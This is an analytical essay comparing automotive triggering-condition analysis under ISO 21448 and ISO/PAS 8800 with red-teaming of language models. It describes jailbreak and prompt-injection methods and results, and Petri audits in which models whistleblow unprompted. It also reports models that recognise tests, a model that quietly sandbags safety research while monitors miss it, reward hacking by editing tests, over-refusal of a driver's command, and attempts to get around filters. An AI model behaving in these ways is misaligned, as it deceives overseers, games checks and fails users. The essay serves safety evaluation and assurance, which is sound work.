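Dataset coverage is a harder problem. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance 2.0*, say that the operational domain is too large to test exhaustively. Developers can report coverage only of the categories they have defined. A dataset that contains every listed combination of weather, light and road type might cover only 30% of the combinations once someone adds the sun's angle to the list. Requiring "complete" data therefore cannot guarantee that the list of categories is complete.

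An assessor may also accept a weak argument because it is well documented. Chen and colleagues, one of whom is from the self-driving company Wayve, note that engineers sometimes draw up the argument to justify decisions they have already made. Loba and colleagues concede that the structure of an argument is always somewhat subjective. Researchers have published methods for measuring confidence in arguments, but Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* and found a gap between these methods and what practitioners need.

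One remedy is to require defeaters, which are explicit reasons why a claim might be false. Developers must refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk. In the low-sun branch, "the designers require both sensors to agree" would be a defeater of the inference. This makes it harder to present only favourable evidence, though the method still depends on somebody thinking of the right objection.

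Assessors have already begun to issue certificates:

| Date | Company | Assessor | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Geely | SGS-TÜV Saar | AI safety process |
| May 2026 | Synopsys | SGS-TÜV Saar | A product |
| August 2026 | Dongfeng | TÜV Rheinland | Management processes of its development centre |

The Geely certificate was the first for a car maker, according to SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025). *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (Cox, 2026) reports that Synopsys, a supplier of chip designs, announced the first certificate for a product. TÜV Rheinland (2026) says its work with Dongfeng demonstrates that companies can apply the document in practice. That is a fair conclusion about the process, but a process certificate does not establish how often a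 particular detector misses people in low sun.

On a page advertising its workshops and audits, TÜV Rheinland also warns that ISO/PAS 8800 is complex to interpret and that its requirements are "not always clearly defined". The company benefits if customers find the document difficult, but it says it took part in developing it, which makes the admission more credible. If the requirements are unclear, two competent assessors could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

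The evidence ISO/PAS 8800 asks for is enough to let a sceptical assessor find many of the gaps in a safety argument, but not enough to guarantee that a certified component is safe. It would help if developers had to commit to their own limits before testing, show how they derived them from the risk to people on the road, and specify which results would stop the release. An assessor could then at least tell whether a limit came from the safety analysis or from the performance the detector happened to achieve. Universal thresholds would help less and would not solve the problem.

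## Does the search for triggering conditions resemble red-teaming a language model?

Like a pedestrian detector, a language model (the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can do harm without anything in it breaking, because some inputs expose a weakness left over from training. Developers look for these inputs by red-teaming, which means probing a model to bring out harmful or unwanted behaviour. This is very similar to searching for triggering conditions. But red-teamers often imitate attackers, and ISO 21448 doesn't cover attacks, so the resemblance is closest for the mistakes a model makes in ordinary use.

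### How red-teaming works

Red-teaming began in the 1960s, when the US military used Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). It later spread to cybersecurity, airport security and machine learning. A red team looks for tasks that make a system fail, rather than measuring how often it copes with a fixed set of tasks, as a conventional test does.

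Researchers disagree about how much the term "red-teaming" covers. One participant in the interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described it as using one language model to attack another "to trigger something". Others wanted testers to hold longer, socially realistic conversations as well as send single prompts.

The testers can be specialists, members of the public or other models. OpenAI credited more than 400 external testers with over 5,000 hours of work on GPT-5, according to VentureBeat. Google DeepMind combines automated tests with manual red-teaming by specialist teams, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, lists 19 red-teaming competitions and 8.5 million conversations.

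Two common types of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model helps with something it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, and the model follows them.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises testers to agree on what counts as a violation before testing, then score the request and the answer separately. It also counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, since most people who ask a model for help with computer security are defenders. On the paper's 1,849 prompts, the leading open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) produced violations 44% of the time. The rate was below 16% for every closed frontier model and below 1% for the best two.

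Developers can then train the model to resist the successful attacks, keep the attacks as tests for later versions, or add guardrails. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes adding guardrails as a common step after red-teaming.

### Attacks on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes several such exercises. For the jailbreak tests, OpenAI switched off the extra safeguards that protect the public version, so the results cover only one layer of defence.

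- Static jailbreaks: attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check whether the model could resist more than familiar attacks.
- Adaptive jailbreaks: attackers read each answer and adjusted their approach over several turns. If an attacker has a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.
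- Prompt injections: resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The share of successful attacks therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18.

A model that withstands 99% of adaptive jailbreak attempts has only a 37% chance of withstanding 100 in a row, assuming the attempts are independent.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can make the newer model look better than it is. OpenAI's attackers wrote the static prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says this is why those models score lower. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. A test made up only of the first model's failures would give the first model a score of 0% and the second about 95%.

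Results also depend on the style of attack. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a study of 15 models by the network company Cisco. The researchers sent about 30,000 single prompts and made nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in more than 1,400 conversations. Some of the success rates were:

| Model | Single prompts | Several turns |
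|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

Nova's result is odd, because an attacker who can adapt should do at least as well as one who can't. One possible reason is that the attackers requested different things in the two sets of attacks. Model settings also affect the results. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest multi-turn rate, 88%, but switching on its reasoning mode roughly halved it.

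The number of failing prompts is also a poor measure of the number of weaknesses. Red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The number of simulated collisions that an optimiser finds is a similarly poor measure.

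### Petri: an audit with ordinary and hostile situations

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) covers a wider range of situations than attacks. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released it as a free tool that works as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to create.
2. A language model called the auditor plays the user, invents whatever files and tools the situation needs, and talks to the model under test. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another.
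3. A second language model, the judge, scores the conversation on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user.
4. The researcher reads the most interesting conversations and revises the seeds.

Some seeds describe an openly hostile user, such as one who wants help with a violent crime and presents the request as fiction. In others, the user means no harm, such as a frightened patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them or a clinician who asks for help with a complicated case.

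Anthropic's pilot tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor, which produced 555 conversations for each model under test. The same five models then judged every conversation, giving each tested model 2,775 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the safest results.

The most useful part for a comparison with SOTIF is an experiment on whistleblowing. Anthropic gave models a routine task inside an invented company, such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models reported the company to outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic considers this inappropriate for current models because they often misunderstand what they see. To find out what set it off, the researchers varied one factor at a time:

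| Factor | Effect on whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| The model acts independently rather than as an assistant | Much more likely |
| The company's leaders appear uninvolved | Less likely |
| The files contain a dramatic cue, such as a warning to keep regulators in the dark | More likely in two Claude models, no measurable effect in the others |
| The activity is explicitly harmless | Less likely, but it still happened |

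In one of the harmless cases, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean, and staff wrote that they wanted to keep this quiet. Anthropic takes the result as evidence that models respond partly to how the story is structured. This is plausible, but a model might also reasonably doubt a company that calls its waste harmless and then hides it. The method keeps the model fixed and changes the scenario, just as a tester might keep a detector fixed and change the angle of the sun.

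Petri's scores are less useful as measurements. Suppose 10 of 100 seeds tempt a model to deceive its user, and it does so in half of those 10. Its overall rate of deception is 5%. If researchers replace ten unrelated seeds with ten more like these, the rate becomes 10%, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the set to 181 seeds, describes the share of relevant seeds as "largely arbitrary" and recommends comparing models with one another rather than relying on the overall rate.

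The judges also disagree. GPT-5 rated several OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Even when one judge scored the same conversations twice, its two sets of scores typically correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85.

### The two practices point by point

| | Search for triggering conditions | Red-teaming and automated audits |
|---|---|---|
| What testers look for | Conditions in which a car without faults behaves hazardously | Inputs that lead a model to harmful or unwanted behaviour |
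| Who chooses the inputs | Engineers, optimisers and ordinary traffic | Specialists, the public and attacker models |
| How they describe the input space | Operational design domain and lists of road, weather and traffic conditions | Risk areas, attack strategies and seed instructions |
| How they recognise a failure | Mostly physical measures, such as distance to an obstacle | A written policy that a person or model applies |
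| Whether they know the frequency in use | Often, from fleet data | Partly for ordinary requests; hardly for attacks |
| What counts as the intended function | A specified driving task | Almost any task involving text or software, within a usage policy |
| How they check a fix | Repeat the scenario, then test the new version more widely | Repeat old attacks, then try new ones |

Red-teamers and automotive engineers choose inputs in more similar ways than the table suggests. Anthropic found that language models were poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch but good at producing variants of ones that a person had written. Automotive engineers divide the work in a similar way between experts and optimisers.

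The input spaces are harder to compare. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* formally defines a triggering condition as a scenario θ, a list of simulator settings, that exposes a weakness and so pushes a safety measure g below zero at any time during the run. For a robot in a warehouse, θ could contain the positions of the shelves, and g could be the robot's distance from the nearest shelf minus 20 centimetres. In red-teaming, a seed instruction can take the place of θ, and the judge's score can take the place of g. But no list of settings can cover everything people might say to a model, and a judge's opinion is much less stable than a distance.

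Testers in both fields have to count false alarms as well as misses, because a chatbot that refuses every request would have no misses. In November 2026, Anthropic criticised tests that count only refusals. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives the company's example of a model that declines all questions about suicide. It would do well on such a test but fail to direct someone in crisis to human help.

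Fleet data can show how often pedestrians cross in low sun. Developers of language models have records of conversations, but they often select the difficult ones for tests, and OpenAI says that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. Two other figures are closer to a normal sample:

- OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.
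- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers the model's use inside the company. Monitoring caught attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

Both figures cover the companies' own work, which probably involves more software engineering than most people's chatbot conversations, and include only behaviour that a monitor detected.

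The two fields check fixes in almost the same way. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier test periods, then starts new rounds with its latest attackers. A car maker would test a retrained detector on the trailer it had missed and on trailers it had never seen. The car maker also has to repeat its other tests, in case retraining has caused new failures. For a language model, the equivalent is checking whether it has started to refuse harmless requests.

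### The case for resemblance

Both practices look for inputs that expose a latent weakness in a system without faults. The chain from condition to harm needs little change to fit a language model. Suppose a user asks about an obscure medicine. The question activates a weakness because the model was trained on few reliable texts about the medicine and doesn't detect that it lacks information. The model outputs an invented dose. Guardrails, a link to a reliable source or the user checking with a pharmacist could still prevent harm.

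Testers cannot prove that either search is complete. A few days after publishing the Astra document, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In SOTIF terms, unknown hazardous scenarios may remain in area 3. Similarly, Anthropic says it added 70 new seeds to Petri because a larger set is more likely to reveal unexpected behaviour.

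ISO has already made the connection to some extent. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York and the car maker Jaguar Land Rover, lists adversarial testing among the methods that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests for value alignment. The specification defines value alignment as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system", but according to the paper it has only a few short sections on the subject.

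They also tested language models in a driving task, which makes the comparison more direct. In an open-source system called Talk2Drive, a driver speaks, software transcribes the words, and a language model chooses a script that controls the vehicle. The team spoke 30 everyday commands to the system with each of four models, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. They recorded the outputs without driving a car. Nobody attacked the system, but several things went wrong:

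- When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help.
- When the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, the transcription in the run with Claude Opus 4.5 came out empty. The model chose a change to the left lane.
- Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took so long that the whole process lasted 105 seconds. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 1.5 kilometres in that time.

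An engineer could enter all three failures in a SOTIF analysis. The empty transcription is a triggering condition, and the weakness is that the system acts on it instead of asking the driver to repeat the command. Feakins and colleagues present the results as proof that such failures can occur and, sensibly with 30 commands, make no claim about how often. Newer models may also respond faster. The refusal is still instructive because Feakins and colleagues attribute it to language models' general tendency to refuse too much. Training a chatbot to decline doubtful requests may make it safer online but more dangerous when it controls a car.

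### The case against it

A hostile user differs from a condition such as low sun because an attacker who finds a successful jailbreak can use it again and share it with others, whereas low sun doesn't become more frequent when a camera handles it badly. The weakness itself can therefore make the trigger more frequent, and a jailbreak that occurred once in a million conversations last month could be common next month. ISO excludes hostile users from SOTIF, either as a cybersecurity threat or as users who abuse a feature, so comparing all of red-teaming with SOTIF means ignoring this exclusion.

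The second difficulty is that general-purpose models have no bounded function. An engineer can say that a motorway assistant need not handle a city crossroads, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that write poems, repair software and discuss illnesses, so almost no input is clearly outside the domain. A usage policy forbids some outputs but doesn't specify the correct answer to every permitted question, so it is hard to tell whether a disappointing answer is a functional insufficiency or a matter of taste.

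This objection is weaker when another company uses the model for a narrower task. A bank can limit its chatbot to questions about accounts, much as Talk2Drive limits a model to a few driving scripts. But Feakins and colleagues point out that such a company doesn't control the training data and has little access to the model's technical details. Although it can define the function, it can't trace a failure to a gap in the data the way ISO/PAS 8800 expects.

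A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Petri's early conversations contained many clues that they were tests. Some messages had dates from 2024, which a newer model could tell were out of date. The auditor also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large collection of real chats. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of its samples from Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast.

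Anthropic tried two remedies in Petri 2.0. It rewrote the seeds to make them more believable and added a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these reduced test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, so the awareness that the remedies removed may not have affected behaviour much. But Anthropic relied mainly on cases where a model stated its suspicion, and has no firm evidence about unstated suspicions. Some models also took less unprompted action in the new tests, probably because the temptations had become too subtle for them to notice.

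Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. An add-on for Petri's third version tests a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use, which is a bit like testing an emergency brake with real sensors instead of simulated ones.

Simulated tests can also mislead car makers, by making a detector look either better or worse than it is. But if a language model behaves better because it recognises a test, it looks safer than it is, and collecting more conversations of the same kind would not correct this.

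The tester can also be unreliable. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra quietly underperformed when OpenAI used it for safety research such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. An optimiser in a driving simulator may get stuck or search in the wrong place, but engineers have no reason to suspect it of holding back.

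Test recognition is the most serious of these objections because it can affect audits of ordinary behaviour as well as attacks. It matters less for some failures, such as missing knowledge. Recognising a test doesn't enable a model to supply a fact it has never encountered, although it might make the model more likely to answer "I don't know".

### Ordinary errors, foreseeable misuse and attacks

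ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, so its categories fit chatbots only by analogy. The analogy works well for some failures and badly for others:

| Trigger | Example with a car | Example with a language model | Treatment of the car example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | A pedestrian crosses in low sun | A user asks about an obscure medicine | Within SOTIF |
| Foreseeable misuse | A driver uses a highway function in a city | A customer asks a shop's chatbot for medical advice | Within SOTIF |
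| Abuse by the user | A driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel | A user jailbreaks a chatbot | Probably feature abuse, outside SOTIF |
| Attack by an outsider | Someone puts a misleading sticker on a stop sign | Someone hides instructions in a web page | Probably cybersecurity |

Invented facts are the clearest case of an ordinary error. The user asks a reasonable question that the model is supposed to answer, and nobody is trying to make it fail. Testers can look for conditions that predict the error, such as rare names or requests for exact references, and measure how often those conditions occur in real conversations.

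Reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to score well without completing its task, belongs here as well. For example, the agent might change a software test so that faulty code passes. Gray Swan measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The loophole resembles an insufficiency of specification, because the person who wrote the test left out something that mattered. The analogy is imperfect because a car doesn't usually search for gaps in its own requirements.

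Resistance to attack is a poor guide to these errors. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Yet Anthropic found that Opus 5 invented facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall.

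Both results can be true if the newer model answers more questions. Suppose the older model answers 70 out of 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and responds "I don't know" to the rest. If the newer model answers 80 and gets 68 right, its correct answers rise from 60 to 68, but its false answers also rise from 10 to 12. Similarly, when engineers lower a pedestrian detector's confidence threshold, it detects more people but also reports more who aren't there.

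Developers often measure the two kinds of failure separately. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI published its results on jailbreaks and invented facts in separate sections.

Foreseeable misuse falls between ordinary errors and attacks, and SOTIF covers it. Direct misuse can trigger a bad output, as when the customer asks the shop's chatbot for medical advice. Indirect misuse leaves nobody to correct the output. For instance, an employee might copy a model's figures into a safety report without checking them, much as a driver might stop watching the road. One source of misuse is users trusting a system too much, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5 surprisingly often sounded sure of an answer when it was not. Users are less likely to check a wrong answer that sounds sure, so a warning to check every answer is unlikely to be enough.

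Whether a use counts as misuse depends on the intended function. A 15-year-old who asks about a dangerous online challenge is misusing a service meant for adults. The same question is ordinary use of ChatGPT, which OpenAI designs for teenagers too and tests on six categories of risk for users under 18. It is also ordinary use when a person in distress reveals their intentions only over a long conversation. OpenAI includes such conversations in its tests, and most of these users are not trying to defeat the model.

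Whether a request is misuse or an attack depends on the user's intent, which a model often cannot detect. A user who rewords a request after a refusal may be an attacker or a nurse with a legitimate question. ISO's exclusion covers deliberate actions that "clearly" violate the intended use, so a cautious developer would analyse the doubtful cases as foreseeable misuse.

An attack can also reveal a weakness that ordinary use would expose. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. A harmless technical manual might contain similar passages, and a model asked to summarise it might start carrying out the steps instead. This is the same weakness that a prompt injection exploits, but triggered by an ordinary document.

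## Which conclusions would the resemblance justify?

A practice from vehicle safety works for language models only if the conditions that make it work for cars also hold for them. They hold more often for ordinary use than for attacks, and more often for a model with one narrow task than for a general chatbot:

| Practice | Ordinary use | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Record trigger, weakness and hazard separately | Works | Works |
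| Sort findings into known and unknown areas | Works as bookkeeping | Same, but goes out of date faster |
| Estimate what remains unfound | Works with a sample of real requests | Fails, because attackers adapt |
| Declare the remaining risk acceptable | Works for some narrow tasks | No agreed basis yet |
| Restrict use to tested conditions | Works for narrow tasks | Limits the damage |
| Monitor use and feed findings back | Works if the developer runs the model | Same, but speed matters more |
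| Cite red-team results in a safety case | Supports narrow claims | Supports narrow claims |

### Separate records for trigger, weakness and hazard

Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in a language with few speakers. A red-teamer could save only the prompt. An engineer used to SOTIF would record the language as the trigger, too little safety training in that language as the weakness, and usable instructions reaching someone who would misuse them as the hazard. From this fuller record, testers could predict that the chatbot will also answer the request in other languages with few speakers, and check this the same day.

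This requires testers to change the trigger while keeping the model the same, which is easier than on a road because they can resend a prompt with one word changed. The weakness is harder to establish. A company that rents a closed model cannot inspect the training data, so its entry under "weakness" is a guess, and the company should mark it as "potential", as ISO does.

The hazard needs its own entry because a model can cause harm while doing exactly what its developers wanted. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticises AI developers for equating safety with a system that meets its intent. For example, a chatbot told to keep users talking may harm a lonely person by succeeding. In SOTIF terms, this is an insufficiency of specification, and a log of departures from intended behaviour would never include it.

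### Known and unknown areas

A developer can list tested requests and note which ones led to harmful answers, but the entries are less stable than those for a car because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a single test will produce a harmless one 99.9% of the time, and the developer will then record the prompt as known and harmless.

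The meaning of a request also doesn't reliably show which SOTIF area it belongs to. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites published attacks that put a refused request into the past tense, another language, a code or a role-play. The developer therefore knows only that certain wordings are harmless, not that all requests on the subject are.

Testers' incentives also affect which failures become known. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and found that testers with little time sometimes kept returning to one risk area because harmful answers were easy to get there. A long list of findings can therefore leave whole subjects untested.

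The four areas are still useful for tracking work if each entry includes the model version, the number of attempts and the number of failures. However many entries there are, they do not show how much is left in area 3.

### Estimating what remains unfound

The zero-event rule and the Good–Turing estimate both need a random sample of real use. For ordinary requests, a developer can draw one from its conversation records. The difficulty is scale, since a test may contain a thousand requests while a popular service handles billions a day.

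Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with this by getting more information out of tests that the model passes. Instead of noting whether a query produced a harmful answer, they measure the chance that it would, which they call its elicitation probability. They then extrapolate:

1. They calculate the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test.
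2. They take the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. They plot the scores against the logarithm of n, where a query at least that bad occurs once in n queries, and fit a straight line.
4. They extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has fallen from six to four, or by a third, so the forecast takes off another third at each step:

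| Queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

An ordinary test of 1,000 queries, with one answer to each, would almost certainly have found nothing.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from small sets of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from larger sets. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

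They also forecast how likely a model was to choose answers that gave it more power or kept it running, depending on the developer's instructions. The average error was five percentage points, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

A factor of ten is a coarse margin, since a forecast of one in 60 could mean anything from one in six to one in 600. The method is still a real advance on a test that reports only "no failures". Engineers will recognise the idea, because an optimiser in a driving simulator also uses how close a car came to a collision to guide its search.

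The main limitation is the assumption that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two differ, and their simulated adversaries, unlike real attackers, did not adapt to the model's answers. Their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold. They expect the method to extend further, but checking this would require an enormous test.

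Publicly available safety tests are far from representative of real use. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts from the same test had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to one another, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. The tests are meant to resemble attacks, so this difference doesn't make them bad tests, but their results can't be used as a failure rate for ordinary conversations.

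Many test prompts are also variations on a template, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts would. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction gives the equivalent of about 150 independent prompts.

Developers can therefore estimate the remaining risk for ordinary errors if they sample real requests and accept a wide margin of error. No comparable estimate exists for attacks, because the mix of attacks depends on which ones have worked so far.

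### Acceptable remaining risk

For a car, the developer can set a limit on harm per hour of driving and compare it with the harm that human drivers cause. A general chatbot has no equivalent unit or human baseline. Measuring harm per message would count a question about soup the same as one about a pathogen, and no human profession answers both. Khlaaf adds that it is hard to set a tolerable level of risk for AI systems because nobody can quantify their new kinds of failure the way engineers quantify the failures of control systems.

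Scale makes this worse, because at a billion messages a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. That might be tolerable for wrong film recommendations, but a single failure could be too many when the message gives help with a weapon. The limit in that case would have to apply to the total number of failures rather than to the rate per message.

Kaur offers a way to turn a judgement about harm into a size of test. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. A clean result then has to shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model fails at the rate in the table and an acceptable one fails half as often, the regulator needs:

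| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Prompts without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

This calculation is sensible, but most of the decision consists of choosing its inputs, which are the factor of 100, the starting odds and the acceptable rate.

Developers also need to add up different kinds of harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that car makers who follow ISO 26262 tend to judge each hazard separately, while UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks for the whole vehicle. A chatbot with hundreds of minor hazards could be judged acceptable on each one and still do a lot of harm in total.

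No developer decided against releasing its model in the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. The risks may have been acceptable, but an outsider cannot tell unless the developer published a limit beforehand. Feffer and colleagues therefore suggest that red teams ask about the threshold of acceptable risk before they start.

The judgement is possible when the task is narrow. Suppose a bank's staff give wrong information about fees in one call out of 200, and the bank wants its chatbot to be wrong at most half as often. About 1,200 randomly chosen conversations without such an error would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the chatbot meets this target. The bank would still need separate limits for rarer and more serious mistakes, such as revealing a customer's balance to somebody else.

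### Restricting use to tested conditions

Khlaaf proposes giving AI systems an operational design domain, as car makers do for driving functions. She argues that without one, a general model has too many possible applications for its risk to be tractable to assess. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than "vehicles" in general.

Her domain has five headings:

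- the application, such as health or finance;
- the people involved, including users, the subjects of the data and anyone who is supposed to check the output;
- the places where harm can enter, from training data to the user interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language;
- assets, such as data, money and equipment.

For instance, a hospital might use a model only to summarise discharge letters for adult patients, with a doctor reading each summary. The developer would assess hazards within those limits and start a new assessment if the hospital wanted to use the model for children. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* also applies the idea of an operational design domain to systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk.

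The most serious objection is that people and models may categorize the world differently. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, give the example of a vision model that labels street art on a building as a bus. The picture could fit well within any human description of "city street, daylight, dry". They argue that a more detailed description, or even more training data, would close only a few gaps and might create false confidence. They propose instead to test the model to find its limits, and then protect the larger system against the gaps, though they admit they do not know how feasible this is.

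Their argument applies at least as strongly to language models. "Discharge letters for adults" is a clear category for a hospital, but the model might fail on letters with a particular table layout that nobody thought to list.

The boundaries of a subject can also be unclear to people. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one attempt to build models for a single subject, asks where the analysis of a certain type of beam ends and general structural mechanics begins. According to the paper, finding a formal test of whether a question belongs to the model's subject is an open engineering problem.

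Someone or something also has to enforce the limit. A pilot is supposed to stay out of extreme weather, but *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a driverless car has to keep itself within its domain and respond safely if it suddenly ends up outside. A chatbot has the same problem when a conversation about a bank account turns to suicide. A bare refusal would keep the chatbot within its domain but would not be safe.

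These objections are good reasons not to treat a written domain as proof of safety, but weaker reasons not to have one. The hospital's limits exclude many hazards, and a program outside the model can enforce some of those limits by accepting only documents from the hospital's own database. Telling the model to stay on the subject is a much weaker safeguard, because a jailbreak can override the instruction.

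### Monitoring in the field

After release, a developer can feed failures back into its tests only if it learns about them and can still change the product. Companies that run a model on their own servers are well placed to do both, because they can keep the full text of a conversation and replace the model for every user at once. A car records only what its sensors detected. A developer that publishes an open-weight model can neither record conversations with the copies other people run nor replace those copies.

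But a record of the conversation may not show the harm. If a model invents a drug dose and the user believes it, the user won't report a problem and the model's output won't indicate one. As with missed pedestrians, developers therefore need people to check random samples as well as complaints and automatic flags.

Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts here too. A developer would track the highest elicitation probability observed so far and estimate how much longer the model could run before a failure became likely. Because the data would come from current use, a changing distribution would be less of a problem, but a new jailbreak could still suddenly make the forecast useless.

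Finding a failure does not guarantee that anyone repairs it. Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to research on jailbreaks had been muted and that many of the vulnerabilities persisted. In a rare exception, OpenAI changed ChatGPT after researchers showed how to make it reveal its training data, but only once they had published their findings, 90 days after telling the company. That delay may be tolerable for a weakness that weather exposes, but it is a long time when an attacker can copy the method.

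Field monitoring is well justified for models that the developer runs. The lesson from Waymo's school-bus failures also applies, since a later failure may look the same as an earlier one but have a different cause.

### Red-team results in a safety case

Since governments and companies began to rely on red-teaming, people have disputed whether it belongs in a safety case (an assurance argument and its evidence). In 2024, Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk "verges on security theater". They found no agreement on its scope, who should do it or what to report. Each exercise covered a limited set of vulnerabilities, so red-teaming could not be expected to guarantee safety from every angle.

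They recommended combining red-teaming with audits and other assessments, and naming any important risk areas that the team knowingly left untested. In all six cases, red-teamers still found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

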